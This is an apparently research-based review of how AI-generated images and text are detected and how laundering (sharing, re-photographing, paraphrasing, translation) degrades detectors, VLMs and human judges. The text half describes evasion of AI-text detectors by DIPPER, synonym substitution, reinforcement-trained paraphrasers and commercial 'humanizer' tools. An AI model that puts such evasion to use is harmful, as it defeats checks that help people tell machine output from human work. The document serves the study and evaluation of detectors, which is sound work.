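Light travels in a straight line from its source, past the edge of an object, to the shadow of that edge. Apart from some lens distortion, a camera keeps straight lines straight. In a photograph, the line from a point on a shadow through the point that cast it must therefore pass through the image of the light source. Farid (2022) explains in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* that all such lines in a scene with one light source must meet at a single point, which may lie far outside the frame. This holds whether the source is a desk lamp or the sun, and for any surface the shadow falls on.

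If the light is in front of the camera, the lines run from each shadow through its object and meet in the upper half of the image plane. If the light is behind the camera, they run from each object through its shadow and meet in the lower half. If it is neither in front nor behind, the lines are parallel.

Take an invented picture of three posts in sunlight, with positions in pixels from the bottom left corner:

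| Post | Tip of the shadow | Top of the post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | (100, 0) | (300, 300) |
| Middle | (600, 100) | (625, 300) |
| Right | (1100, 100) | (1000, 300) |

All three lines pass through (700, 900), so one light could have cast these shadows. If a generator had drawn the right-hand shadow 100 pixels too long, with its tip at (1200, 100), the shadow's line would pass 212 pixels from the point where the other two meet, but few viewers would notice the error.

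Nobody can mark points perfectly, so Farid looks for the point *v* with the smallest total squared distance to all the lines:

v = (Σ nᵢnᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ nᵢnᵢᵀpᵢ.

Here pᵢ is any point on line i, and nᵢ is a unit vector perpendicular to that line. For the faulty picture, *v* is about (624, 710), and the left, middle and right lines miss it by 42, 52 and 24 pixels. The misplaced shadow's line has the smallest miss, so the calculation shows that the shadows are inconsistent but doesn't identify the wrong one.

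Small misses prove nothing, because they can come from imprecise marking or from the lens. How small is "small" depends on the distances involved. On the middle line, the light is four times as far from the shadow's tip as the top of the post is. If someone marks both ends with independent errors of typical size *e*, the error grows along the line and reaches

e · √(3² + 4²) = 5e

at the light. Two pixels of marking error become ten.

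Suppose the picture is 1,440 pixels wide and Facebook halves it to 720. All the coordinates halve, and lines that met at one point still do. But if a person can still mark points only to within two pixels, the error at the light is still ten pixels, equivalent to 20 in the original. A line that missed by 15 pixels was outside the error before the upload, but in the copy it misses by 7.5, which is within it. The 212-pixel miss shrinks to 106 and remains obvious. Compression also blurs the shadow's edge, and if that doubles the marking error, it doubles the error at the light as well. Resizing loses less precision where the shadow was already soft, because the soft edge shrinks along with everything else.

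Re-photographing an image does surprisingly little harm to the test. A photo of a flat print or screen, even one taken at an angle, keeps straight lines straight, so lines that met at one point still meet unless the page is curled or the lens distorts the image. The test can therefore still work after processing that removes fine-detail traces, provided that the fault is large and the picture has enough clear shadows from one dominant light. It can't be used on a portrait or a street on a cloudy day, because they lack those shadows.

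### What geometric tests have found

Farid applied this test to 25 pictures of three cubes on a sunny pavement, made by OpenAI's DALL·E 2, and all 25 failed. The same geometry applies to perspective, because parallel edges in a scene must converge on one vanishing point. In 25 generated kitchens, the lines of the floor tiles converged to within a few pixels, but the edges of the counter above didn't point to the same place. Reflections were worse, and in 22 of 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur in front of a mirror, the reflection obviously didn't belong to the scene.

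Drawing lines by hand is slow, so Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, trained three classifiers that use geometry instead of pixels. One receives only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight line segments, and the third a map of the perspective at each point. To keep fine-detail traces from helping, they first trained an ordinary pixel classifier and kept the images that it classified wrongly or with low confidence. On indoor scenes where the pixel classifier had an AUC of 0.51, the line classifier reached 0.82. Across all tests, the geometric classifiers' AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.97.

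This is better evidence for a signal outside the fine detail than anything the encoder studies provide, but it doesn't prove that the classifiers detected impossible geometry. A generator that favours symmetrical rooms seen from straight ahead would also produce unusual but physically correct patterns of lines, which would be a content-choice signal. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics of the lines and shadows separated real from generated images better than chance, which fits this explanation. The trained classifiers did better, though, and their heat maps often highlighted actual errors, such as two chairs with shadows from different lights. The classifiers were trained on one generator, Kandinsky 3, and also worked on most others but not on DeepFloyd.

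The three checks also partly duplicate each other. On indoor images from Stable Diffusion XL, the line and perspective classifiers each missed about 13%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same 1.6% of images, but they both missed 3.7%.

### Shared, printed and photographed

RRDataset, described in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, is the most thorough test of how image degradation affects detectors, VLMs and people. It contains 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images, each in an original, a shared and a re-digitized version. Six of its seven themes are sensitive, including war, disasters and public health, and the seventh is everyday life. For the shared version, the RRDataset team sent each image two to six times through services such as WhatsApp, WeChat, Facebook and X. For the re-digitized version, they used four methods, each on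 a quarter of the images: scanning a colour print, photographing a print, photographing a screen and photographing a projection.

They tested 17 detectors and 10 VLMs. All but one of the detectors had further training on 2,500 unprocessed images from the collection, while the VLMs received only instructions. This selection gives the percentage of images that each system flagged as AI-generated:

| System | AI: original | AI: shared | AI: re-digitized | Real: original | Real: shared | Real: re-digitized |
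| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5 | 92.8 | 64.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| DIRE | 89.7 | 90.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| AIDE | 79.0 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 21.1 | 21.3 | 16.9 |
| GramNet | 81.3 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 25.4 | 24.3 | 38.0 |
| SAFE | 98.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 11.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 79.4 | 69.2 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 23.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.1 | 71.3 | 62.3 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 14.6 |
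| Gemini 2 Flash | 72.1 | 52.2 | 46.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

DIRE has a diffusion model reconstruct the image and uses the reconstruction error as evidence. Repeated sharing did not reduce its accuracy. After re-digitization, however, it classified nearly all fakes and photographs as real, so its 98.9% accuracy on real images isn't evidence that it could tell them apart. SAFE did the same after sharing alone. Robustness to one kind of laundering therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to another. These accuracies are measured at a single cut-off, so they don't show whether DIRE still ranked fakes as slightly more likely to be generated than photographs.

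AIDE combines CLIP features with measures of noise and texture. It lost only 2.9 points on re-digitized fakes, and the RRDataset team suggest this is because CLIP captures meaning, which re-digitization leaves intact. Two of their own results count against that explanation. GramNet, which uses texture, lost even less, though it also flagged many more real images. And without the further training, AIDE caught 56.0% of the original fakes, 13.4% of the shared ones and 28.8% of the re-digitized ones, according to the supplement to *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*. AIDE had CLIP features with and without that training, so they weren't enough on their own, just as they weren't for P2G on faces shared on Facebook.

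AIDE's performance is also steady but modest. Its balanced accuracy on re-digitized images is 79.6%, slightly below DRCT-ConvB's 80.3%. DRCT-ConvB lost 29 points on fakes, but it started much higher and rarely flagged real photographs as fake.

### Vision-language models on the same images

The best VLMs did very well on the original images without any training for the task. GPT-4o flagged more fakes than 16 of the 17 detectors did and had higher balanced accuracy than 15 of them. But seven of the ten VLMs caught fewer than half of the original fakes.

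GPT-4o's miss rate on fakes rose by 17 percentage points after sharing and 27 points after re-digitization, while its false positive rate tripled. Its balanced accuracy fell from 94.5% to 73.1%. If it had been relying on mistakes of meaning, and those mistakes had stayed visible, its performance should have held up. Either it had been using fine detail or the mistakes had become harder to see, and it is impossible to tell which from these totals.

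An experiment with prompts gives a hint. One prompt told the models to reason step by step about what the picture shows, including missing shadows, disconnected reflections, faulty perspective and unnatural hands, as well as texture. With two examples in each case, switching to this prompt from the standard one changed GPT-4o's accuracy as follows:

| Prompt | Original | Shared | Re-digitized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
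| Standard | 91.9% | 84.1% | 74.6% |
| Step by step | 96.3% | 83.6% | 71.5% |
| Warns about processing damage | 95.7% | 88.2% | 78.6% |

Looking for faults helped GPT-4o on clean images but slightly hurt it overall on degraded ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed much the same pattern, though Gemini 2 Flash improved on re-digitized images. The most helpful prompt for GPT-4o described compression blocks, scanner dust and the wavy patterns of photographed screens, and told the model to disregard them. Part of its drop in performance therefore came from mistaking damage for evidence of AI generation, rather than from a lack of evidence.

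### People, before and after practice

The 192 people in the RRDataset study viewed images on a 4K screen with no time limit. One group judged everyday scenes and the other judged the sensitive themes. Each person judged 120 images, went through a short practice phase with two examples, and then judged more images in the same way. The table gives the percentage of images they called AI-generated.

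| Group | AI: original | AI: shared | AI: re-digitized | Real: original | Real: shared | Real: re-digitized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday, before | 64.9 | 46.9 | 42.0 | 18.4 | 28.4 | 16.5 |
| Everyday, after | 66.4 | 66.3 | 63.2 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 20.3 |
| Sensitive, before | 46.2 | 23.3 | 29.2 | 15.8 | 20.9 | 34.9 |
| Sensitive, after | 58.6 | 42.2 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 13.2 |

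Before practice, people lost about as much accuracy on degraded images as the VLMs did. On re-digitized images of sensitive themes, they did worse than guessing because they suspected real photographs more often than fakes. After practice, the everyday group recovered almost completely. Its members caught as many shared fakes as original ones and wrongly suspected fewer shared photographs than before.

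So the shared everyday images still contained usable evidence that people had at first failed to use. Two examples seem like too few to explain such a gain, and everyone had also just judged 120 images. Without a group that skipped the examples, it is impossible to tell whether the examples or the earlier judging helped.

The recovered evidence seems to come more from flaws in texture, clarity and lighting than from mistakes of meaning. Each time participants called an image AI-generated, they chose a reason from a list of 14. The low-level reasons were texture, edges, clarity, distortion and overall hue. The middle-level reasons were light and shadow, shape, missing content, symmetry and reflection. The high-level reasons, which concern meaning, were layout, perspective, theme and unreality. For shared images, the share of answers citing texture, edges or clarity doubled, from 25.8% to 52.4%.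 For re-digitized images, the share citing light and shadow, reflection or hue rose from 24.1% to 42.3%, and only about a tenth of answers cited layout or realism.

The processing alters these qualities. Sharing blurs edges, and a photographed screen has glare and the wrong colours. Many participants were probably treating damage as a sign of generation, much as GPT-4o did. When asked to mark the most telling part of an image, people who saw originals or shared copies marked the main subject, while those who saw re-digitized copies spread their attention over the background. Participants also knew that the task had become harder, and were somewhat or very certain of only 22.7% of their judgements on re-digitized images, compared with 51.8% on originals.

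The practice result is encouraging for semantic evidence in everyday scenes because it shows that observers can learn to discount the damage. But people's stated reasons are weak evidence of what they actually used. The study also didn't mark which fakes contained a visible fault, so it can't show how many of the faults people found in the originals they could still find in the copies, which is the number that matters most here.

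### Do current models see the faults?

Models newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are much better at some of this, at least on clean images. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 VLMs and 1,667 adults to tell real portraits from AI versions of the same faces made in July 2025. Adults in their twenties averaged 88.5% and those in their sixties 65.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 fakes but also flagged 22.7% of the real portraits as fake.

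The models' stated reasons followed their verdicts. When a model mentioned overly smooth skin, its accuracy was 24 points higher than usual on AI portraits and 78 points lower on real ones. A model that labels a portrait as AI tends to describe the skin as smooth, whether or not it is. Some concrete cues carried a little information beyond the verdict, but a plausible explanation from a VLM is not evidence that the fault exists.

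The participants' own reports fit the semantic argument just as poorly. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and device, texture was the only one of nine visual cues on a checklist that was associated with higher accuracy. At least on portraits, then, the useful cue was the kind that compression damages. People who said they had looked at eyes or abnormal text did slightly worse.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SalArt-VQA*, tested the recognition of faults directly. They collected 475 generated images, each with one obvious fault that a person can point to, such as an extra finger, and 356 similar real photographs. For each faulty image, a model had to answer whether there was a fault, which part of the scene it was in, which box on the image contained it and what was wrong. Here are four of the 20 VLMs alongside human raters:

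| Observer | Faulty images flagged | All four answers right | Real photographs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 53.3% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 32.6% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 1.9% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro detected nearly every fault but also reported faults in half of the real photographs. Zhang and colleagues also made 119 faulty images by altering one body part in a generated picture. When they showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the unaltered pictures and offered "none of these" as an answer, it did not choose that answer to all three questions about the fault for any picture. The cheaper Flash Lite was a far more useful yes-or-no detector. Only four of the 20 models flagged more than half of the faulty images.

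People had selected the images for having an obvious fault, so the near-perfect human scores show that the questions have clear answers, but not that people find most faults in ordinary use. The images were also all clean, and a model that can't locate an extra finger in a sharp picture is unlikely to locate one in a screenshot of a screenshot.

Training on examples of broken physics helps, but can teach the wrong lesson. Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, rendered 500 scenes with graphics software, each in a correct version and ten versions with a known fault, such as a missing reflection or a shadow pointing the wrong way. LLaVA-1.5, a small older VLM, was at chance before training. After training, it scored 64.0% at naming the fault in new scenes, against 82.0% for people. (The score is F1, which counts both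 misses and wrong labels, averaged over the types of fault.)

Esfahani and colleagues then produced the same faults by another method. For example, if the training images had wrong shadows because the light had moved, the new ones had shadows pasted in from another rendering. LLaVA's score fell to 40.8%. The faults were the same, so the model had partly learned the traces of the method that produced them. Laundering could remove such traces just as it removes a generator's, so a detector trained on "physical" faults may be much less robust than its name suggests.

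### Faults that are no longer there

Everything so far assumes that the fake contains a mistake, which becomes less likely with each generation of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates this by giving leading generators from 2022 to November 2025 the same prompt, a person explaining a diagram of cell division to a meeting. The images become much more realistic over those three and a half years.

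Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, measured how this affects detection. They took 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in small legal disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, had GPT-4o describe each one, and gave the descriptions to six image generators. Then 136 people and four VLMs judged the resulting images, which no platform had compressed.

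| Generator | Flagged by people | Flagged by VLMs, average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |

People did slightly better than chance on Gemini-3-Pro-Image, although Tan and colleagues call the result indistinguishable from chance. People flagged 35.8% of the real photographs and a higher share of these fakes, for a balanced accuracy of about 56%. The VLMs missed nearly all of the best fakes, but they flagged none of the 200 real photographs, so every image they flagged in this test was AI-generated.

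People saw the images at a height of 280 to 450 pixels and couldn't zoom in. This mild degradation may have hidden small faults, but it can't easily explain the gap between generators, because all the images had the same treatment and the gap is even wider for the VLMs.

Visible faults have become rarer, but nobody has a good figure for how rare. Zhang and colleagues kept 356 faulty images out of about 13,000 from recent generators. That 2.7% is not an error rate, because they discarded faulty images whose composition was complicated or whose fault was hard to describe. They also show a picture from ChatGPT Image 2, one of the newest generators in their study, that looks plausible overall but has several clear irregularities.

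Physical effects remain hard for image editors. *PICABench* (2025) tests whether an edit had the right consequences, using specific questions such as whether a new object also appears in the mirror. On reflections, OpenAI's score rose from 52.6% with GPT-Image-1 to 61.2% with GPT-Image-1.5, and Google's from 56.0% with Nano Banana to 61.4% with Nano Banana Pro. Across all types of effect, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 67.0% and Nano Banana Pro scored 63.3%. The tests use difficult edits, so these scores are weak evidence of how often an ordinary generated picture contains a mistake, but they do suggest that a forensic analyst should check mirrors and shadows before counting fingers.

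Developers are also working on removing such faults. *ControlVP* (2025) found inconsistent vanishing points in images from models of the Stable Diffusion XL era and offers a tool that lets users correct them by marking the outlines of buildings. GenShield's repair function corrects a wider range of faults. Developers can therefore use a published check as a guide to what the next generator should get right.

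A detector can therefore miss a degraded fake for two different reasons. If laundering has hidden a fault, an investigator who finds an earlier copy may still be able to see it. Practice helps as well, as the everyday group in the RRDataset study showed. If the generator never made the fault, the original file is no more useful than a degraded copy. Participants in the study by Tan and colleagues barely improved over a session either, scoring 63.2% on the first five images and 64.2% on the last five, though they had no practice phase like RRDataset's.

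The earlier invented example of a hand with six fingers shows how large the second kind of loss can be. If a better generator makes that mistake in 5% of its pictures instead of 15%, the total variation distance (TV) drops from 0.14 to 0.04, and the best possible balanced accuracy on untouched files falls from 57% to 52%. The signal would still appear perfectly robust in a test that only compares clean with laundered copies.

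One response is to check whether several pictures of the same place are consistent. Real photographs taken from different positions must all fit a single three-dimensional scene, and generating several consistent views is still hard. *Geometric Inconsistency Localization in Multi-View Image Sets* (2026) presents a method, DEFECt3R, that marks the pixels where the views are inconsistent. The method could expose a fake even if each picture passes inspection on its own, but only if the forger supplies more than one.

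## What do paraphrase and translation do to the word statistics of AI text?

Compression can remove a photograph's fine detail but leave coarser traces. Text has fewer signals that can survive laundering, because its artifact signals lie in which words appear and in what order. A paraphrase changes both, and a translation replaces every word.

### From word probabilities to a verdict

The simplest detectors run a text through a reference language model and average the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each word. Suppose a language model wrote "The committee will meet on Monday to discuss the budget", and somebody changed this to "The panel will convene on Monday to examine the budget". With invented probabilities, and counting each word as one token, the scores are:

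| Original | Probability | Log | Paraphrase | Probability | Log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.20 | −1.61 | The | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| committee | 0.02 | −3.91 | panel | 0.005 | −5.30 |
| will | 0.15 | −1.90 | will | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| meet | 0.20 | −1.61 | convene | 0.03 | −3.51 |
| on | 0.30 | −1.20 | on | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| Monday | 0.20 | −1.61 | Monday | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| to | 0.60 | −0.51 | to | 0.60 | −0.51 |
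| discuss | 0.50 | −0.69 | examine | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| the | 0.80 | −0.22 | the | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| budget | 0.10 | −2.30 | budget | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| **Average** | | **−1.56** | | | **−2.28** |

If the detector flags every text that averages above −2, it catches the original and misses the paraphrase. The three new words account for about 90% of the drop. The rest comes from "budget", which is unchanged but less predictable after "examine the" than after "discuss the". Detectors based on word ranks, such as GLTR, work similarly.

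A plain average has a weakness, because some passages are predictable whoever writes them. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, correct for this by comparing the words in the text with the alternatives that the model considered at the same points:

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ̃) / σ̃.

Here log p(x) is the total log-probability of the text. To get μ̃ and σ̃, the detector draws a random word from the model's predictions at each position, given the real preceding words, and takes the mean and standard deviation of the resulting totals. The score is called probability curvature because machine-written text tends to be near a peak in probability, where most substitutions would make it less probable. If the totals for both example sentences have a mean of −27 and a standard deviation of 6, the original scores (−15.6 + 27)/6 = 1.9 and the paraphrase scores (−22.8 + 27)/6 = 0.7. On real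 passages, Bao and colleagues found typical scores of about 3 for machine text and about 0 for human text. The older DetectGPT uses a similar idea but compares the text with about a hundred altered copies, which makes it roughly 340 times slower.

The detector in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) uses two related language models and divides one average by another:

B = (first model's surprise at the text) / (first model's surprise at the second model's predictions).

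Surprise is the negative log-probability averaged over the text. An odd prompt can lead a model to write improbable words, which would look human if judged by average surprise alone. The second model's predictions after those words tend to be surprising too, so dividing by their surprise partly cancels the effect of the prompt. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. In *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, Shportko and Verbitsky (2026) found a median ratio of about 1.0 for human texts and used a cut-off of 0.901.

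Researchers call these methods zero-shot because they need no labelled examples. A trained classifier, by contrast, learns from texts labelled as human or AI. Its developer typically adjusts the weights of a small language model, such as RoBERTa, until it can tell the two apart. The classifier learns which features to use, so it can pick up patterns in word choice or punctuation that an average probability would miss, including patterns specific to one generator.

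### DIPPER and the first tests

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known paraphrasing test in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They trained their paraphraser, DIPPER, on different English translations of the same foreign novels, since two translators will put the same paragraph into different words. DIPPER has one setting for how many words to change and another for how much to reorder.

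At a 1% false positive rate, DetectGPT caught 70.3% of passages written by GPT-2 XL. It caught 28.7% after DIPPER's lightest paraphrase and 4.6% after the strongest. By an automatic measure, 94.3% of the strongest paraphrases were still close enough in meaning to the originals.

The detection rate of OpenAI's own classifier fell less, from 21.6% to 14.8%, but it was already missing most of the text before paraphrasing. On text from the newer GPT-3.5, DetectGPT caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate, even without paraphrasing. RankGen caught more of the GPT-2 XL passages after the strongest paraphrase than before (28.5% against 13.5%), an early sign that paraphrasing can add evidence of AI generation as well as remove it.

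Krishna and colleagues proposed that the developer of a language model store everything the model writes and search that archive for passages with the same meaning as a suspect text, instead of relying on word statistics. With 15 million stored passages, this caught between 80% and 97% of paraphrases at a 1% false positive rate. The limit that Sadasivan and colleagues derived doesn't apply to this method, because the archive provides evidence that isn't in the text. But the method only works for models whose developers keep an archive and let others search it.

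*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of over six million generated texts from 11 models, covering eight domains and 11 kinds of attack. It found that the 12 detectors tested were easy to fool. An attack, an unfamiliar generator, or a change in how a generator samples words could be enough.

### Paraphrasing the human texts too

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors on a sample from RAID. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts and kept it fixed. Unlike most earlier researchers, they altered the human texts in the same ways as the AI texts. The table shows the share of texts that each of five detectors flagged. The synonym attack replaces about a fifth of the words.

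| Detector | AI: original | AI: DIPPER | AI: synonyms | Human: DIPPER | Human: synonyms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 30% | 14% | 0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 69% | 59% | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| Average log-probability | 21% | 6% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| RADAR (trained) | 24% | 21% | 16% | 3% | 1% |
| RoBERTa (trained) | 23% | 19% | 17% | 7% | 1% |

Paraphrasing with DIPPER lowers Binoculars' true positive rate by only six points, a much smaller drop than DetectGPT's in 2023. But Binoculars also wrongly flags 14% of human texts after they are paraphrased, so the gap between its true and false positive rates narrows from 73 points to 54.

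Paraphrasing only the AI texts would have hidden this. Binoculars' AUC then rises from 0.85 to 0.93, because DIPPER leaves patterns that help separate its output from untouched human writing. When both classes go through DIPPER, the AUC is 0.81. Taking screenshots of only the fake images in a test creates the same problem. DIPPER also made the AI texts' scores more alike, so more of them ranked above a typical human text but fewer passed the strict cut-off.

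By an automatic measure, synonym substitution preserves meaning better than DIPPER, yet it reduces Binoculars' performance far more. The worked example suggests this is because a program that swaps in synonyms can easily pick an improbable word such as "convene". DIPPER is a language model, so it probably tends to replace one likely phrase with another. Synonym substitution had almost no effect on how well the two trained classifiers ranked the texts, which suggests they depend less on each word's probability than Binoculars does.

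Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrasing as a defence, rewriting every suspect text five times and scoring the results with Fast-DetectGPT. The gap between the average scores of AI and human texts shrank from 4.80 to 1.18, and the AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.81. The rewriting removed a good deal of information about who wrote each text, and by the data processing inequality it could not have added any.

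Like Krishna and colleagues' DIPPER, some commercial tools are designed to evade detectors. Shportko and Verbitsky ran 201 AI texts through one of them, GPTinf. Binoculars' F1, which combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.75 to 0.55. The F1 of a trained RoBERTa classifier fell from 0.76 to 0.66, and that of five simple features, such as word length and sentence variation, fell from 0.72 to 0.67. The first figure in each pair comes from a larger test set, so differences between the samples may explain part of the drop.

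Other such paraphrasers can lower detection rates even further. Shill and Nandi cite an experiment in which Ranganath and Ramesh used reinforcement learning to train a paraphraser to evade detectors, which then caught an average of 0.1% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), commercial detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-rewritten abstracts after a "humanizer" tool had processed them.

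### Short texts

Text length changes the results as much as many attacks do. If the pattern in the worked example continued for 100 words instead of ten, the numerator of the Fast-DetectGPT score would grow tenfold, but the standard deviation would grow only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The original's score would rise from 1.9 to 6.0 and the paraphrase's from 0.7 to 2.2. A long paraphrase can therefore score as more machine-like than a short original.

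When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's true positive rate fell from 72% to 32%, as expected. RADAR appeared to improve, from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts. Binoculars stayed stable.

Single sentences are even harder to detect. In *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on DetectRL, a benchmark of abstracts, news, stories and reviews. At a 1% false positive rate, RADAR caught 72% of AI paragraphs but 28% of AI sentences, and Fast-DetectGPT caught 15% of paragraphs and 0.8% of sentences. These rates are for unaltered text, and polishing or round-trip translation generally lowered them.

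### What a trained detector has seen

The public version of RADAR, which its developers trained against a paraphraser, caught 24% of AI texts in Shill and Nandi's RAID sample. In *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) trained it further on ChatGPT's versions of Reuters news articles. It then caught an average of 97% of such articles from six generators, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. The two collections differ in difficulty, but training on text similar to the test articles probably explains much of the gap.

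Training on the right generator can matter just as much. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points, then wrote a new abstract from those. This is a severe paraphrase of human text, because the findings stayed the same but the wording became the model's.

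For every model version, four public detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites at a 1% false positive rate. RoBERTa classifiers trained on the same version they had to detect typically caught 99.9%. Classifiers trained only on a vendor's earlier versions still caught over 85% in 18 of 20 cases. In the other two, they caught 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

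The failures follow vocabulary. Nakajima and Mizuno counted how often each word appeared in two versions' rewrites, which gives two distributions, P and Q. They measured the distance between them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

The divergence is 0 when two versions use each word at the same rate and 1 when they share no words. The larger the divergence between two versions, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were the versions furthest from their nearest predecessors. If paraphrasers behave the same way, a detector's success on paraphrased AI text will depend more on whether its training data resembled the paraphraser's vocabulary than on which model wrote the original.

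Catching nearly all rewrites from every known model meant falsely flagging more human text. Running all 23 classifiers side by side caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites but falsely flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single classifier trained on a mixture of all 23 versions' rewrites flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The commercial detector Pangram similarly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

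One alternative needs only a few examples of each new source. In *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) define style as whatever a paraphrase changes. They train a language model to recover a human text from a machine paraphrase, using one summary of the original's meaning and another of its style. The meaning summary is fixed, so training pushes the style summary to capture what the meaning summary leaves out. A detector can then compare a suspect text's style with that of known AI texts.

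With five examples from the target model, this method scored 96 on a measure restricted to false positive rates below 1%. Binoculars scored 69 on the same measure, and several weak detectors scored 50. Paraphrasing with DIPPER lowered the scores, but by much less when the examples included DIPPER's output. This makes sense if a paraphrase replaces the generator's style with the paraphraser's, because the detector then needs examples of the paraphraser's style.

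Detectors that look beyond single words may not need such examples. In *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026), a detector based on how each sentence leads to the next stayed about 91% accurate after both paraphrasing and round-trip translation, without retraining. Several detectors based on word probabilities scored below 75%. These accuracies don't show how much AI text the detector would catch if its false positive rate had to be very low.

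### Translation

A one-way translation removes the original words, so any statistics that depended on them are lost. Some of the sentence structure may remain, but a detector has to work in the target language, which can be a serious obstacle. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh and found that those trained on English both flagged human writing as machine text and missed actual machine text. Zero-shot detectors with properly chosen thresholds still missed much of the machine text, and detectors trained on Kazakh failed on text in a different script.

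The translation system also leaves its own statistical traces, though these may be faint. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) cites results from CoAT, a large Russian collection, in which detection was 99% accurate on freely generated text but only 62% on machine translations. A translation system has to follow the source sentence, so it has fewer choices than a model writing freely, and its own patterns have less room to show. But as Kirichenko points out, CoAT used different models for different tasks, so the choice of models may account for some of the gap.

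Round-trip translation returns the text to a language that the detector handles well, and the loss of accuracy is often moderate. *ARB* cites a test on ChatGPT answers that had been translated, summarized or paraphrased. Trained classifiers that were nearly perfect on the original answers lost 12 to 13 points of balanced accuracy. The figure covers all three operations, so the loss from translation alone could be larger or smaller.

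### Human writing that looks machine-made

Translation can leave a machine's statistics in human text as well as in AI text. Shill and Nandi tested this on DetectRL. After round-trip translation, RADAR flagged 37% of human documents at a threshold that flagged about 1% of the originals. Its AUC on unaltered texts was 0.92. The usual test translates only the AI texts, which raised the AUC to 0.96, so translation seemed to make RADAR better. Translating both classes lowered it to 0.55, close to guessing.

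*Relational Over-Regularization* reports far fewer false positives on human documents after round-trip translation than after direct rewriting of their style. Round-trip translation only approximates a more common situation, in which someone writes in one language and publishes a machine translation in another. Evidence on that situation is scarce. None of the 73 studies Kirichenko reviewed estimated false positive rates for both formal and translated Russian prose.

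There is more evidence on polishing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a language model lightly edited human-written abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero 38%. These are false positives if the reader wants to know whether a human did the research and wrote the first draft, but not if the reader wants to know whether a model chose any of the words.

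Polishing with AI can also make text look more human to a detector. Schnell describes an experiment by Liang and colleagues on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays, but only 11.6% after an AI tool had polished them. The likely reason is that the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and the tool replaced the writers' plain vocabulary with less common words. The same edits could make the essays look more AI-generated to a classifier that has learned which words recent models overuse.

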